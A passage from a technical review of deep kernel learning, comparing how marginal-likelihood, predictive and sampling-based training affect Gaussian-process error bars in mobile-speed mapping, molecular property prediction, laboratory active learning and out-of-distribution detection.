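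The protocol also helped to prevent overfitting. Zhu and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset for validation and kept the version of each model with the best validation log likelihood. They also used the validation data to tune the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the deep basis kernels and $\beta$ for SVDKL with the 2020 loss. The ELBO models had no such weights.

### Internet speeds in Georgia and New Mexico

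Few papers in this literature report coverage figures, but Zhu and colleagues do so for maps of mobile internet speed. Their data are speed tests by the company Ookla from 2019 to 2025, averaged by quarter over small map tiles. Georgia has 517,139 measurements and New Mexico has 133,512. The models predict the logarithm of the speed from longitude and latitude.

The table shows how many test targets fell inside the 95% intervals.

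| State and speed | SVDKL, urban | SVDKL, rural | Deep basis kernel, urban | Deep basis kernel, rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, download | 96.3% | 94.7% | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| Georgia, upload | 96.0% | 93.3% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| New Mexico, download | 96.1% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| New Mexico, upload | 96.0% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

SVDKL's coverage was within two percentage points of the target, but its intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. They were therefore slightly too wide in cities and slightly too narrow in rural areas, a mild form of the error in the two-noise example. The deep basis kernel's intervals were narrower in cities and wider in rural areas, and a map of its predicted standard deviations roughly matched the spread of repeated measurements in the training data. The practical gain was small, with test log likelihood rising by between 0.001 and 0.027.

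These figures are weak evidence of how well the model predicts on new inputs. Zhu and colleagues treated each quarterly measurement as independent and split the measurements at random, so a tile in the test set will often have appeared in the training set with measurements from other quarters. Holding out whole counties would be a harder test.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues keep more of the marginal likelihood. By the chain rule of probability, it is a product of predictions, each conditioned on the targets before it. Their conditional marginal likelihood drops the first $m-1$ of these:

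$$\log p(\mathbf y)=\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}),\qquad \mathrm{CLML}=\sum_{n=m}^N\log p(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

The early terms score predictions made from almost no data, so they depend mainly on the prior. Suppose two models learn an unknown constant from precise measurements, one with a prior standard deviation of 1 and the other with 100. If the first target is 1, its log density is about 4 nats lower under the wider prior. After that, both models predict almost identically, but the log marginal likelihood remains about 4 nats higher for the narrow prior.

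This can lead to poor hyperparameters. Lotfi and colleagues fitted a GP to 50 points with the noise standard deviation fixed at twice its true value. Selecting the kernel by marginal likelihood gave one that predicted well from 15 points or fewer but worse from all 50. The conditional marginal likelihood, which scored the last few points given the first 45, tracked the test log likelihood much better.

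They then trained the deep kernels mentioned earlier, which had two hidden layers of 50 units, on 100 to 700 points. On the smallest training sets, the conditional objective improved the test log likelihood as well as the error. Conditioning on a larger share of the data generally worked better.

The results were less clear on transfer tasks, in which a deep kernel learns from one set of tasks and predicts on another. For estimating the head poses of unfamiliar people, the mean squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another, but both differences are smaller than their standard errors. For recognising characters from a different dataset, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% with one kernel and from 75.1% to 76.0% with another, but fell from 76.0% to 75.6% with a third.

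Lotfi and colleagues recommend the objective to fix underfitting caused by the early terms, but they say it does not fix overfitting, because training still fits the held-back targets. In the coin-flip example, a network that has sorted 200 random targets into two groups can condition on 180 of them and predict the other 20 with a standard deviation of 0.01. It scores about 100 nats higher on those 20 than a kernel that correctly predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those 20 targets are not a valid test of the network, because training already used them to arrange its features.

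### Replies to the conditional version

Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and crossvalidation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to leave-$p$-out cross-validation averaged over every $p$ and every held-out set. The conditional log marginal likelihood, averaged over orderings of the data, keeps only the smaller values of $p$. If it holds out a single point, it becomes leave-one-out cross-validation.

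Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, objects that the conditional version still scores a stretch of the learning curve, when only its end matters. Suppose the objective adds up the scores on the last ten of 100 points. Model A scores −1.0 on each of them, while model B improves steadily from −1.3 to −0.9. The totals are −10 and −11, so the objective favors A, although B predicts better once it has all the data. Kirsch shows a failure of this type on a simple binary problem. It can occur when the model whose prior suits the data better at first is further from the truth in the long run. The disagreement disappears with enough data, but Kirsch warns that this can take a lot of data.

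In defense of the original objective, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that PAC-Bayes theorems link a high marginal likelihood to good performance on new data, and it calls the debate "far from concluded". This is weak reassurance for deep kernels, because the guarantee assumes a prior chosen before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues add that the theorems bound the average error of single draws from the posterior, not the error of their averaged prediction.

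### Error bars where there are no targets

Training with a predictive loss sets the width of the error bars from the model's errors on the training targets. Those errors are informative when there are many noisy measurements, but when there are few, a large network can fit every target exactly. Each tenfold reduction in the error bar then raises the predictive log likelihood by 2.3 nats per point, so the predictive term alone would shrink the error bars as far as the model allows. Only the penalties and the validation data counteract this. Holding out a tenth of the data for validation provides about 1,500 points on Pol, but only ten on a 100-point dataset.

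Far from the training data, there are no errors to learn from, so the predictive width depends on how the network happens to extrapolate its features. The model still does not account for other networks that fit the training data equally well. In the earlier split of the variance, the new loss changes the last-layer part but leaves the feature part at zero.

The experiments hardly test this. Apart from the one-dimensional example, Zhu and colleagues used at least 12,000 training points, and every baseline used a single setting of the network's weights. Lotfi and colleagues did train deep kernels on 100 points, but they reported only errors and log likelihoods and did not measure coverage. It is still unknown how a deep kernel trained on either objective would compare with one averaged by HMC on the same small dataset.

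## Small scientific datasets: molecules, materials and choosing the next experiment

A laboratory may need a day to make and test one material, so chemists and materials scientists often train models on ten to a few hundred measurements. Deep kernels overfit most on datasets of this size. Many laboratories also use the model to choose the next experiment, so a wrong error bar affects which data they collect.

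### How a narrow error bar misdirects a search

In active learning, the aim is to learn a whole function, and the simplest rule is to measure wherever the predicted variance is largest. In Bayesian optimisation, the aim is to find the input with the highest value, such as the composition of the strongest alloy. A common rule there is to maximise the expected improvement over the best value $b$ found so far. If the model predicts $f(x)$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is

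$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb E\big[\max(f(x)-b,\,0)\big]=(\mu-b)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-b}{s},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Suppose the best value so far is 1. A candidate similar to the current best has a predicted mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its expected improvement is 0.040. An unfamiliar candidate has a predicted mean of 0.5 and, if the model is well calibrated, a standard deviation of 0.5. Its expected improvement is 0.042, so the rule selects it. If an overfitted model instead predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 for the unfamiliar candidate, its expected improvement falls to about $5\times10^{-9}$. The rule then keeps selecting candidates similar to the current best, even though the unfamiliar one has a 16% chance of beating it.

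Active learning is less sensitive to the overall scale of the error bars. If every error bar is ten times too narrow, the widest one is still at the same input. Active learning suffers when error bars are too narrow at unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones, which feature collapse causes.

An overconfident prediction lowers the score on a fixed test set, and somebody may notice. In a sequential search, the selection rule avoids inputs with falsely narrow error bars, so the measurements that would expose the error may never be made. Zhang and colleagues warn that point estimates of hyperparameters are especially prone to overfitting early in a search. The laboratory also refits a deep kernel after each measurement, so if different initialisations lead to different optima, as they did on the 200 points, the choice of the next experiment depends partly on the random seed.

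### Sharing one network across thousands of molecular tasks

Drug discovery has many related tasks but few measurements for each. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) learns one set of network weights $\mathbf w$ from all the training tasks and refits only the few kernel parameters $\boldsymbol\eta$, such as the noise and the lengthscales, on each new task.

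Each training task has a support set $S$ of labelled molecules for fitting and a query set $Q$ for scoring. Training solves two nested problems:

$$\boldsymbol\eta_T^*(\mathbf w)=\arg\max_{\boldsymbol\eta}\,\log p(\mathbf y_S\mid\mathbf w,\boldsymbol\eta),\qquad \mathbf w^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf w}\,\operatorname{mean}_T\,\log p\big(\mathbf y_Q\mid\mathbf y_S,\mathbf w,\boldsymbol\eta_T^*(\mathbf w)\big).$$

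The inner problem is empirical Bayes with only a few hyperparameters, so it is largely safe from overfitting. The outer problem favors features that let a GP fitted to the support set predict the query set well.

Changing $\mathbf w$ also changes the best kernel parameters, and the gradient has to include this effect. Let $\ell$ be the negative log marginal likelihood on the support set and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\boldsymbol\eta$. The implicit function theorem gives

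$$\frac{d\boldsymbol\eta_T^*}{d\mathbf w}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\boldsymbol\eta\,\partial\mathbf w}.$$

With four kernel parameters, $H$ is a $4\times4$ matrix and easy to invert exactly.

The network is already fixed when it is applied to a new task, so it cannot adjust the molecules' features to match their targets. The method also avoids the cause of the rank-one collapse in the previous section, which was that a regression dataset contains only one function. With thousands of tasks, the network has thousands of functions to learn from and can learn which molecules tend to behave alike. The method relies on the new task resembling the old ones.

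Chen and colleagues tested the method on FS-Mol, a benchmark of molecules measured against different proteins, with 4,938 training tasks and 157 test tasks. They gave each model between 16 and 256 labelled molecules from the test task. In classification, their method beat every other method at every size, including a deep kernel trained separately on each task. In regression, it had the best average rank at every size, but its advantage over the runner-up, deep kernel transfer, was statistically significant only with 64 or more molecules. Deep kernel transfer learns all its parameters across tasks and keeps them fixed on a new task, including the noise level.

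Refitting the kernel parameters of a trained deep kernel transfer model did not improve it. Fitting separate kernel parameters to each task apparently helps only if the network also learns its features that way during training.

These FS-Mol scores measure how well the models rank molecules or explain the variation in their activity, but they don't assess the error bars. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues scored the predicted distributions. They froze several networks trained on FS-Mol and fitted an ordinary GP to the networks' features on four design tasks from outside the benchmark, using 32 or 64 labelled molecules. The table gives test log likelihoods, where higher is better. A fingerprint is a standard list of structural fragments that involves no learning.

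| Features | Docking | Antibiotics | Antivirals | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | −1.14 | −1.67 | −4.60 | −1.09 |
| Ordinary multi-task network | −1.99 | −3.69 | −6.40 | −7.25 |
| Deep kernel transfer | −1.17 | −1.60 | −4.98 | −1.03 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | −1.14 | −1.50 | −4.78 | −1.00 |

The multi-task network learned from the same tasks without a GP, and its features gave by far the worst scores. Sharing data across tasks is therefore not enough, and the training objective also matters. The gain over the fingerprint is modest, and the fingerprint did better on antivirals.

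Chen and colleagues then used the same GPs for Bayesian optimisation, starting from 16 poor molecules. The search found good molecules fastest with their features on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, antivirals, it was faster with the multi-task network's features, even though these gave the worst log likelihood on that task. Success in a search is weak evidence of calibration, because a model with badly calibrated error bars can still rank the best candidates correctly.

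The method also needs plenty of related data. On another benchmark, with 20 labelled molecules per task, its area under the ROC curve was 98.2% on a collection of 93,127 compounds, compared with 66.5% for the best rival trained from scratch. On a collection of only 1,427 compounds, it scored 67.7%, below the best rival's 74.7%. Chen and colleagues object that the fully Bayesian approach makes strong and often unrealistic assumptions, but they did not test a deep kernel with sampled weights.

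### Sampling a deep kernel in the laboratory

A laboratory studying a new material may have no data from related tasks. In that case, it can use the software package GPax to sample a deep kernel's weights. Ziatdinov's *Source code for gpax.models.dkl* shows that the default network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units with hyperbolic tangent activations and outputs two features. For an image patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the network has 8,610 weights and biases.

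Every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, every bias has a heavier-tailed Cauchy prior, and the kernel parameters have log-normal priors with a median of 1. The example in the documentation runs three HMC chains in parallel on one GPU, each with 333 warm-up iterations and 333 samples.

These priors discourage over-correlation. If two inputs produce unrelated patterns of +1 and −1 in the last hidden layer, the difference between their values on either feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32\times2}=8$, eight times the median lengthscale. The function values at two such inputs are therefore almost independent under the prior. Wide error bars at unfamiliar inputs may reflect this prior as much as the data.

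GPax's built-in summary covers the kernel parameters and the noise but not the weights or the predictions, so a user would have to compare the chains' predictions separately.

In *Active learning in open experimental environments*, Ziatdinov, Liu and Kalinin (2022) compared HMC, a single optimised model and an ensemble of optimised models as ways to train a deep kernel on small datasets. They generated 1,000 noisy curves, each with one peak, and a target that depended on the peak's position and width. They made a second data channel by shifting each peak by a small random amount, which hid some information about its position.

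The task was to find which channel predicts the target better. Ziatdinov and colleagues trained a deep kernel on a small part of each channel and chose the channel with the narrower average error bar on the remaining curves. This works only if missing information makes the model more uncertain. Over 30 random choices of training data, HMC identified the right channel most reliably, especially with the least data. The ensemble was generally better than the single optimised model.

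They also let the models choose each measurement, starting with 2% of the curves. The algorithm rewarded a channel when using it reduced the average uncertainty. The right channel's average reward was 1.0 with HMC and 0.455 with the ensemble, while the wrong channel's was −0.125 with both. On microscope data from a thin film of lead titanate, HMC and the ensemble both settled on the channels expected from physics, but HMC separated the channels more clearly.

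This is direct evidence that sampling a deep kernel's weights helps when data are scarce. But the test only measures which of two average error bars is narrower, so a model whose error bars were all ten times too narrow could get a perfect score. As with the 200 points, only the sampled model had priors on its weights, so regularisation may explain part of its advantage.

Laboratories differ in how they fit these models. *Physics discovery in nanoplasmonic systems via autonomous experiments* (2021) trained a deep kernel for an electron microscope by maximising the marginal likelihood. It also suggests freezing a network trained on an earlier, similar experiment to save computation. Freezing has the further advantage of taking the network's weights out of the optimisation. *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment* (2024), also about electron microscopy, describes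 learning the weights and kernel parameters by sampling or variational inference. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) used an ordinary GP and fixed its lengthscales at values chosen from benchmarks instead of optimising them on the new measurements.

### Sampled networks without a Gaussian process

If the weights have a posterior distribution, the network already gives error bars and may not need a GP on top. *Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Neural Networks for Discontinuous and Nonstationary Data* (Ziatdinov, 2024) raised this question and compared sampled networks with ordinary GPs. The networks had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, which makes 737 weights and biases with one input variable. Each run began with four measurements, and each later measurement was taken at the input with the largest predicted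 variance.

The six one-dimensional test functions had sudden jumps, changes in frequency or isolated spikes, as might occur at a transition between phases of a material. By the last step, the sampled network had a lower squared error than the GP on five of the six. Two other network architectures also did so on five. The networks' log likelihoods were better than the GP's or close to them, except on a function with several jumps, where no model was reliable. On two-dimensional functions, starting from ten random points, the networks concentrated their measurements along the boundaries between phases, while the GP chose many points in regions where the function changed little.

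The results show that sampling hundreds of network weights can give useful predictions from very few data, without tuning the network to each function. They do not show that averaging beats optimisation, because Ziatdinov also sampled the GP's hyperparameters. The difference between the two models therefore comes from the kinds of function they can represent. The study did not include a sampled deep kernel, so it is unknown from these results whether one would do as well. The functions also favoured the networks, because a GP with one lengthscale handles jumps badly. The networks' advantage appeared mostly in the later steps, when more data were available.

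Ziatdinov estimated that the networks took at least several times as much computation as the GPs. To reduce this computation, Allec and Ziatdinov (2025), in *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks*, sampled only some of the layers. They trained the whole network by ordinary optimisation, then froze most layers and gave the rest Gaussian priors centred on the trained weights.

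Allec and Ziatdinov tested this on two molecular datasets (solubility and hydration energy) and two materials datasets (the fatigue strength of steel and the conductivity of oxides), with 437 to 1,184 points each. Each run started with 5% of the points (22 to 59 measurements) and added 200 more, one at a time. They always sampled the output layer and varied which hidden layer they sampled with it.

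Sampling the first hidden layer gave the best results. On the molecular datasets, its accuracy approached that of a fully sampled network and the coverage of its 95% intervals moved steadily towards 95%, in nearly a quarter of the computing time. When a later hidden layer was sampled instead, log likelihood and coverage fluctuated strongly from step to step. The ranking was the same on the materials data, although progress on the steel data was less steady.

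This is relevant to deep kernels because ordinary DKL also models uncertainty only in the part of the model after the features. In a one-dimensional test, sampling only the last hidden layer and the output gave unreliable error bars where the function oscillated quickly. Uncertainty about the early layers seems to matter, as splitting the variance into a last-layer part and a feature part would suggest. However, the networks had no GP layer, and a GP might represent the last-layer part better than a few sampled weights do.

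Allec and Ziatdinov also checked convergence. Between 95% and 99% of the sampled weights had $\hat R$ between 1.0 and 1.1, so the chains agreed much better than Izmailov and colleagues found for some weights of larger networks. The priors probably explain part of this agreement, because centring them on one trained network favours one of the many equivalent arrangements of its units and makes the chains less likely to separate. Allec and Ziatdinov suggest that an automated laboratory could lengthen the warm-up or change the priors when more than 10% of the weights fall outside this range, and call a person if that fails.

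Simulated data can be used to centre the priors, which avoids using the measurements twice. Allec and Ziatdinov trained a network on computed hydration energies, centred the priors on its weights, and then ran active learning on experimental values with added noise. With a prior standard deviation of 1, this gave clearly better errors, log likelihoods and coverage than priors centred on zero. A standard deviation of 0.1 worked less well because it kept the model too close to the simulation. On the band gaps of 1,000 non-metals, both kinds of prior eventually gave similar errors, but the simulation-based priors still had substantially better coverage.

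### Deep kernels in Bayesian optimisation

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared optimised deep kernels with sampled networks and ordinary GPs on 15 problems. These included standard test functions, aligning an interferometer, designing a material to absorb oil spills, and three problems with many inputs. Most runs began with between 5 and 20 measurements. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units, and every model used expected improvement to choose each new measurement.

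No model was consistently best. The deep kernel matched the GP on two simple test functions but did badly on Ackley, a function with many local peaks. Among the networks with uncertainty in all their weights, those sampled by HMC generally did best. The abstract calls deep kernels "relatively competitive" and concludes from this that averaging over all the weights may be unnecessary. The paper's overall ranking supports this only weakly, because deep kernels rank among the poorer models, behind ordinary GPs.

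An infinitely wide network performed best on problems with many input variables. This model is a GP whose fixed kernel is the limit of a random-weight network's kernel as its layers widen. It compares inputs as a network would, but has no weights to learn. With so few measurements, a good fixed kernel worked better than a learned one.

Li and colleagues also combined the mean of one model with the uncertainty of another. On problems with many inputs, the best combination used HMC's mean and the GP's uncertainty, so HMC seems to have helped there by improving the mean predictions rather than the uncertainty estimates. Training the deep kernels with the conditional marginal likelihood was not clearly better than training them with the ordinary marginal likelihood.

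Ensembles of ordinary networks did poorly here, although Ziatdinov and colleagues had found ensembles useful for deep kernels. With less data, separately trained networks ended up with more similar weights and disagreed less, so the ensemble could become more confident. For ordinary GPs, optimised hyperparameters did slightly better on several synthetic functions, but averaging over hyperparameters was often more effective on the real-world problems.

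### Computing while the experiment runs

On datasets this small, optimising a deep kernel may take longer than sampling, despite sampling's reputation for being slow. The table gives the average time in seconds for one complete trial on five of Li and colleagues' problems.

| Problem | Ordinary GP | Optimised deep kernel | Network sampled by HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann (test function) | 8 | 123 | 663 |
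| Interferometer | 16 | 939 | 690 |
| Pest control | 4 | 268 | 66 |
| Cell coverage | 10 | 593 | 101 |
| Lunar lander | 459 | 3,140 | 3,119 |

The optimised deep kernel took longer than the HMC network on 10 of the 15 problems. The HMC networks had no GP layer, so a sampled deep kernel would take longer than they did. Still, the slowest HMC trial took 71 minutes in total, which is short compared with many single experiments.

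*Work While They Sleep* (2026) proposes running fully Bayesian optimisation while waiting for an experiment to finish. Its applications include the calibration of a robotic chemical analyser, where each measurement takes about four minutes, and the light stability of solar-cell materials, where each batch takes 18 hours. Its deep kernel is much smaller than those in most of the experiments above, with one hidden layer of 16 units and an output of eight features. It has $16d+155$ hyperparameters for $d$ inputs, or 251 for six inputs.

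The paper fixes the lengthscales at 1, so the optimiser cannot offset smaller features with shorter lengthscales, as it can under ordinary weight decay. A prior on the weights therefore limits how far the network can separate the training points.

For comparison, the paper also fits the single most probable setting, using four restarts of 500 gradient steps each. The HMC run by Ober and colleagues on the 200 points needed 220,000 gradients, 110 times as many. At a millisecond per gradient, the run would take 3 minutes and 40 seconds, which barely fits between two measurements on the analyser but is negligible beside an 18-hour batch. In Bayesian optimisation, the kernel ensemble of Zhang and colleagues ran 3.1 to 5.4 times faster than a sampling-based method. This speedup is valuable when each measurement is a quick simulation, but it hardly matters when the laboratory has to wait overnight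 for a result.

Model settings sampled while an experiment is running do not reflect its result. One remedy, which follows from Bayes' rule, is to weight each sampled setting by the probability density it assigned to the result. A setting that assigned a density of 0.8 then counts eight times as much as one that assigned 0.1. If nearly all the settings assigned the result a low density, a few of them receive most of the weight, and the laboratory has to run the sampler again before it can trust the error bars.

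## Inputs unlike the training data: distance-preserving networks and tests with a known answer

A search for new materials or molecules often considers candidates unlike anything measured so far, and it uses the model's error bars to choose among them. Sampling the network's weights or changing the training objective affects those error bars only indirectly. Other methods restrict the network itself, so that it is less likely to map an unfamiliar input to features like those of the training data. These methods keep a single setting of the weights and need only one pass through the network per prediction.

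### How a strange input gets a familiar error bar

Take a squared exponential kernel with a signal variance and lengthscale of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and one training input. A new input lies at a distance of 10 from the training input. The first line below applies the kernel to the raw inputs. The second applies it to the features of a network that places the two inputs only 0.1 apart:

$$\rho=e^{-10^2/2}\approx 0,\qquad s_*^2=1-0=1;$$
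$$\rho=e^{-0.1^2/2}=0.995,\qquad s_*^2=1-\frac{0.995^2}{1.01}=0.020.$$

The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.14, because the second kernel treats the new input as almost a repeat of the training input.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, showed this with a classification task that had two clusters of points in a plane. They then passed a grid of unrelated points through the network. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line and mapped a grid point far from both clusters onto one of them.

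They blame the training objective, which rewards over-correlated training points, and prove that the determinant in the complexity term shrinks towards zero as the features become collinear. The proof covers only the training inputs. The objective has no term for any other input, so training does not prevent the network from mapping unfamiliar inputs close to the training features. Whether it does so depends on the architecture and the data.

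### Limits on squeezing and stretching

The remedy is to bound the distance between features on both sides:

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert g_{\mathbf w}(x)-g_{\mathbf w}(x')\rVert\;\le\;b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse. The upper bound keeps the features of similar inputs close together, so the GP can generalise from a training point to its neighbours.

Two ingredients provide these bounds. A residual block adds its input to its output, computing $x+r(x)$, where $r$ is a small network. Spectral normalisation limits how much $r$ can stretch distances. It estimates each weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can lengthen any vector, and scales the matrix down if this value exceeds a limit. If $r$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c<1$, it can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the difference between two inputs.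 One block therefore multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$, and $L$ blocks in a row give

$$a=(1-c)^L,\qquad b=(1+c)^L.$$

With $c=0.5$ and two blocks, $a$ is 0.25. The features of the two inputs in the example are then at least 2.5 apart, and the standard deviation is at least 0.999. With $c=0.9$ and two blocks, $a$ is 0.01, so the features may be only 0.1 apart, as in the collapse calculated above. Adding blocks also weakens the guarantee, since with $c=0.5$ and ten blocks, $a$ is about 0.001.

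The upper bound alone gives no protection, because a network that maps every input to the same features satisfies it. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, which applies the remedy to climate models with more than 10,000 outputs, states only the upper bound, $(1+c)^L$. Its networks have about five layers. With $c=0.9$, for example, they could stretch distances by a factor of 25 or shrink them by a factor of 100,000.

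For images, the lower bound cannot hold everywhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the network of van Amersfoort and colleagues reduces them to 640 features, so at every image the pixels can change in some directions without changing the features, to a first approximation. Reversible networks, which never reduce the number of dimensions, can guarantee both bounds, but van Amersfoort and colleagues say they need much more memory and can be hard to train. A third option is to add a penalty on the network's gradients to the loss, but this is only a soft constraint and makes training less stable.

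Batch normalisation complicates the upper bound because it can stretch features. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of its scaling factors were above 1 and that the largest was about 12, so they limited these factors too.

Even a network that satisfied both bounds would only preserve distances between raw inputs. For images, these distances are a poor measure of unfamiliarity. For example, a strange object in front of a familiar background may change only a few pixels.

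The GP's parameters are also unconstrained. A lengthscale of 100 would give inputs at a distance of 10 a correlation of 0.995, even if the network did not shrink distances. This is less of a danger, because one lengthscale has to suit all the training points. But training estimates the signal variance only from the training inputs, and the function may vary more or less elsewhere.

### SNGP and DUE

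Two models use this constraint with different GPs. Jeremiah Liu and others introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020, and van Amersfoort and colleagues followed with deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE).

SNGP approximates the GP with a fixed number of random features $\varphi(x)$, computed from the network's output, and a linear layer. In regression with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, its function variance is

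$$\varphi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(x),\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\lambda I+\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\sum_{n=1}^N\varphi(x_n)\varphi(x_n)^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is the prior precision of the linear layer's weights. Suppose an unfamiliar input's random features point in a direction in which the training inputs have an average squared component of only 0.001. With $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma_n^2=0.1$, the variance in that direction is roughly $1/(1+0.01N)$. The standard deviation is 0.30 with 1,000 training points and 0.01 with a million, even if none of the extra points is anywhere near the new input.

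DUE uses inducing points instead. An input whose features are far from all the inducing points has almost no correlation with any of them, so its variance stays near the prior variance however large the dataset is. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the two methods in a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data. As expected, SNGP's intervals in the gap were wide with 1,000 training points but, with a million, were as narrow as those near the data, while DUE's were similar in both cases.

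DUE is also easy to train. It needs no pre-training, and its initial inducing points and lengthscale come from the features of a random subset of the data. On CIFAR-10 it works with ten inducing points and runs 3% slower than an ordinary classifier.

The main experiment trained deep kernels on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they were more uncertain about photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image.

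| GP layer | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

The unconstrained SVDKL classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly but could not detect unfamiliar ones at all, so accuracy does not reveal feature collapse.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, though, because the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a wide residual network with spectral normalisation. Testing a wide residual network without spectral normalisation would have shown how much of the gain came from the architecture. The GP layer matters too, since GPDNN reached 0.876 on VGG-19.

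Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya's guided deep kernel learning, mentioned earlier for its tests of ordinary deep kernels, instead leaves the network unconstrained. Its guide is an infinitely wide network, the fixed-kernel GP that did well in Bayesian optimisation with many input variables. During training, the deep kernel learns how confident to be on new points from the guide's uncertainty there. This addresses the gap in the usual objective, which covers only the training data. The resulting error bars can only be as good as the guide's kernel, which cannot adapt its measure of similarity to the task.

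### Thirteen datasets with a known posterior

Detecting house numbers is an indirect test, because nobody knows how uncertain a model ought to be about them. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression tasks for which the right uncertainty can be computed. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as the chemical measurements of white wines, and replaced the targets:

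1. Draw a function at random from a known prior.
2. Evaluate it at between 336 and 4,771 training inputs and add noise of known size.
3. Condition the same prior on these noisy targets, and draw 1,000 functions from the resulting posterior.

This reference posterior is correct apart from sampling error, because step 3 uses the prior that generated the function. In a check, its 90% intervals contained the true function value 90% of the time. Wizgall and colleagues used three priors: a GP, a sum of 200 decision trees, and a neural network with 50 hidden units. They combined these with four noise patterns and two data-coverage settings and repeated each combination ten times, giving 3,120 tasks.

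Let $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ be the mean and variance of the reference posterior, and $\hat f(x)$ the prediction of the model under test. The correct epistemic uncertainty of that prediction is its expected squared error over all the functions that the data still allow:

$$U(x)=v(x)+\big(\hat f(x)-m(x)\big)^2.$$

Wizgall and colleagues call the second term the deployment gap. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the best prediction the data permit. They do not use the model's actual error as the standard, because a model can happen to be right in a region without data, where confidence is not justified.

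They compared 17 methods, including an exact GP, DKL, a version of SNGP that learns how noise varies between inputs, and eight types of neural network without a GP. They also included a variational latent GP (VLGP), which has no neural network and uses one sparse GP for the function and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. They left out DUE. The main score is the rank correlation between a method's epistemic uncertainty and $U(x)$, which is 1 if the method puts the test inputs in exactly the right order.

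The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The exact GP, VLGP and SNGP were the top three under all three priors, so their lead did not depend on the true functions being drawn from a GP. SNGP scored 0.65 and DKL 0.38. The neural networks had an average rank of 9.1 when the true functions came from a network and 9.8 otherwise. The tree-based methods depended much more on the prior, with average ranks of 9.0 and 12.8.

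The exact GP and DKL are useful to compare because both maximise the exact marginal likelihood, for 150 to 500 steps, and both assume a single noise level. The GP has at most 25 hyperparameters, while the DKL network can have up to about 37,000 weights and outputs only two to eight features. DKL does worse, as expected if empirical Bayes becomes unreliable with many hyperparameters, but the two kernels differ slightly too. The tasks also favour the GP, because they have at most 21 input variables and a network helps less on such tasks than on images.

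The difference between SNGP and DKL is harder to interpret because SNGP has spectral normalisation as well as a different GP approximation, a flexible noise model and a different training loss. SNGP's weakness with very large datasets would have little effect with fewer than 5,000 training points.

### Removing the outer fifth of the data

In the first coverage setting, the training inputs are spread like the test inputs. In the second, the training set excludes the fifth of the dataset farthest from its centre, so about 20% of the test inputs require extrapolation. Both settings have the same number of training points.

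The methods ranked almost the same in both settings, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. Because $W$ compares only rankings, the uncertainties could still have been worse without the outer data.

Many methods gave higher epistemic uncertainty where the measurements were merely noisy, and the size of this error did depend on coverage. Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric (noise) uncertainty is correct, because noisy data provide less information about the function. Wizgall and colleagues therefore measured how far each method's correlation exceeded the true one. When the outer data were missing, the excess fell from 0.20 to 0.14 for SNGP. It rose from 0.29 to 0.39 for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training and averages over draws from it. A laboratory that used the epistemic uncertainty of a model with this weakness to choose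 its next measurement might keep returning to noisy inputs instead of exploring new ones.

### Does preserving distance cause the improvement?

Wizgall and colleagues also added spectral normalisation to the eight types of neural network without a GP. As a control, they trained each type with strong weight decay instead. They used a rank correlation to measure how well the features preserved distances between nearby inputs. They needed this check because they allowed singular values of up to 3, which is too large for the theoretical lower bound to apply.

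Spectral normalisation raised this correlation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by only 0.01. The effect on epistemic uncertainty depended on the method:

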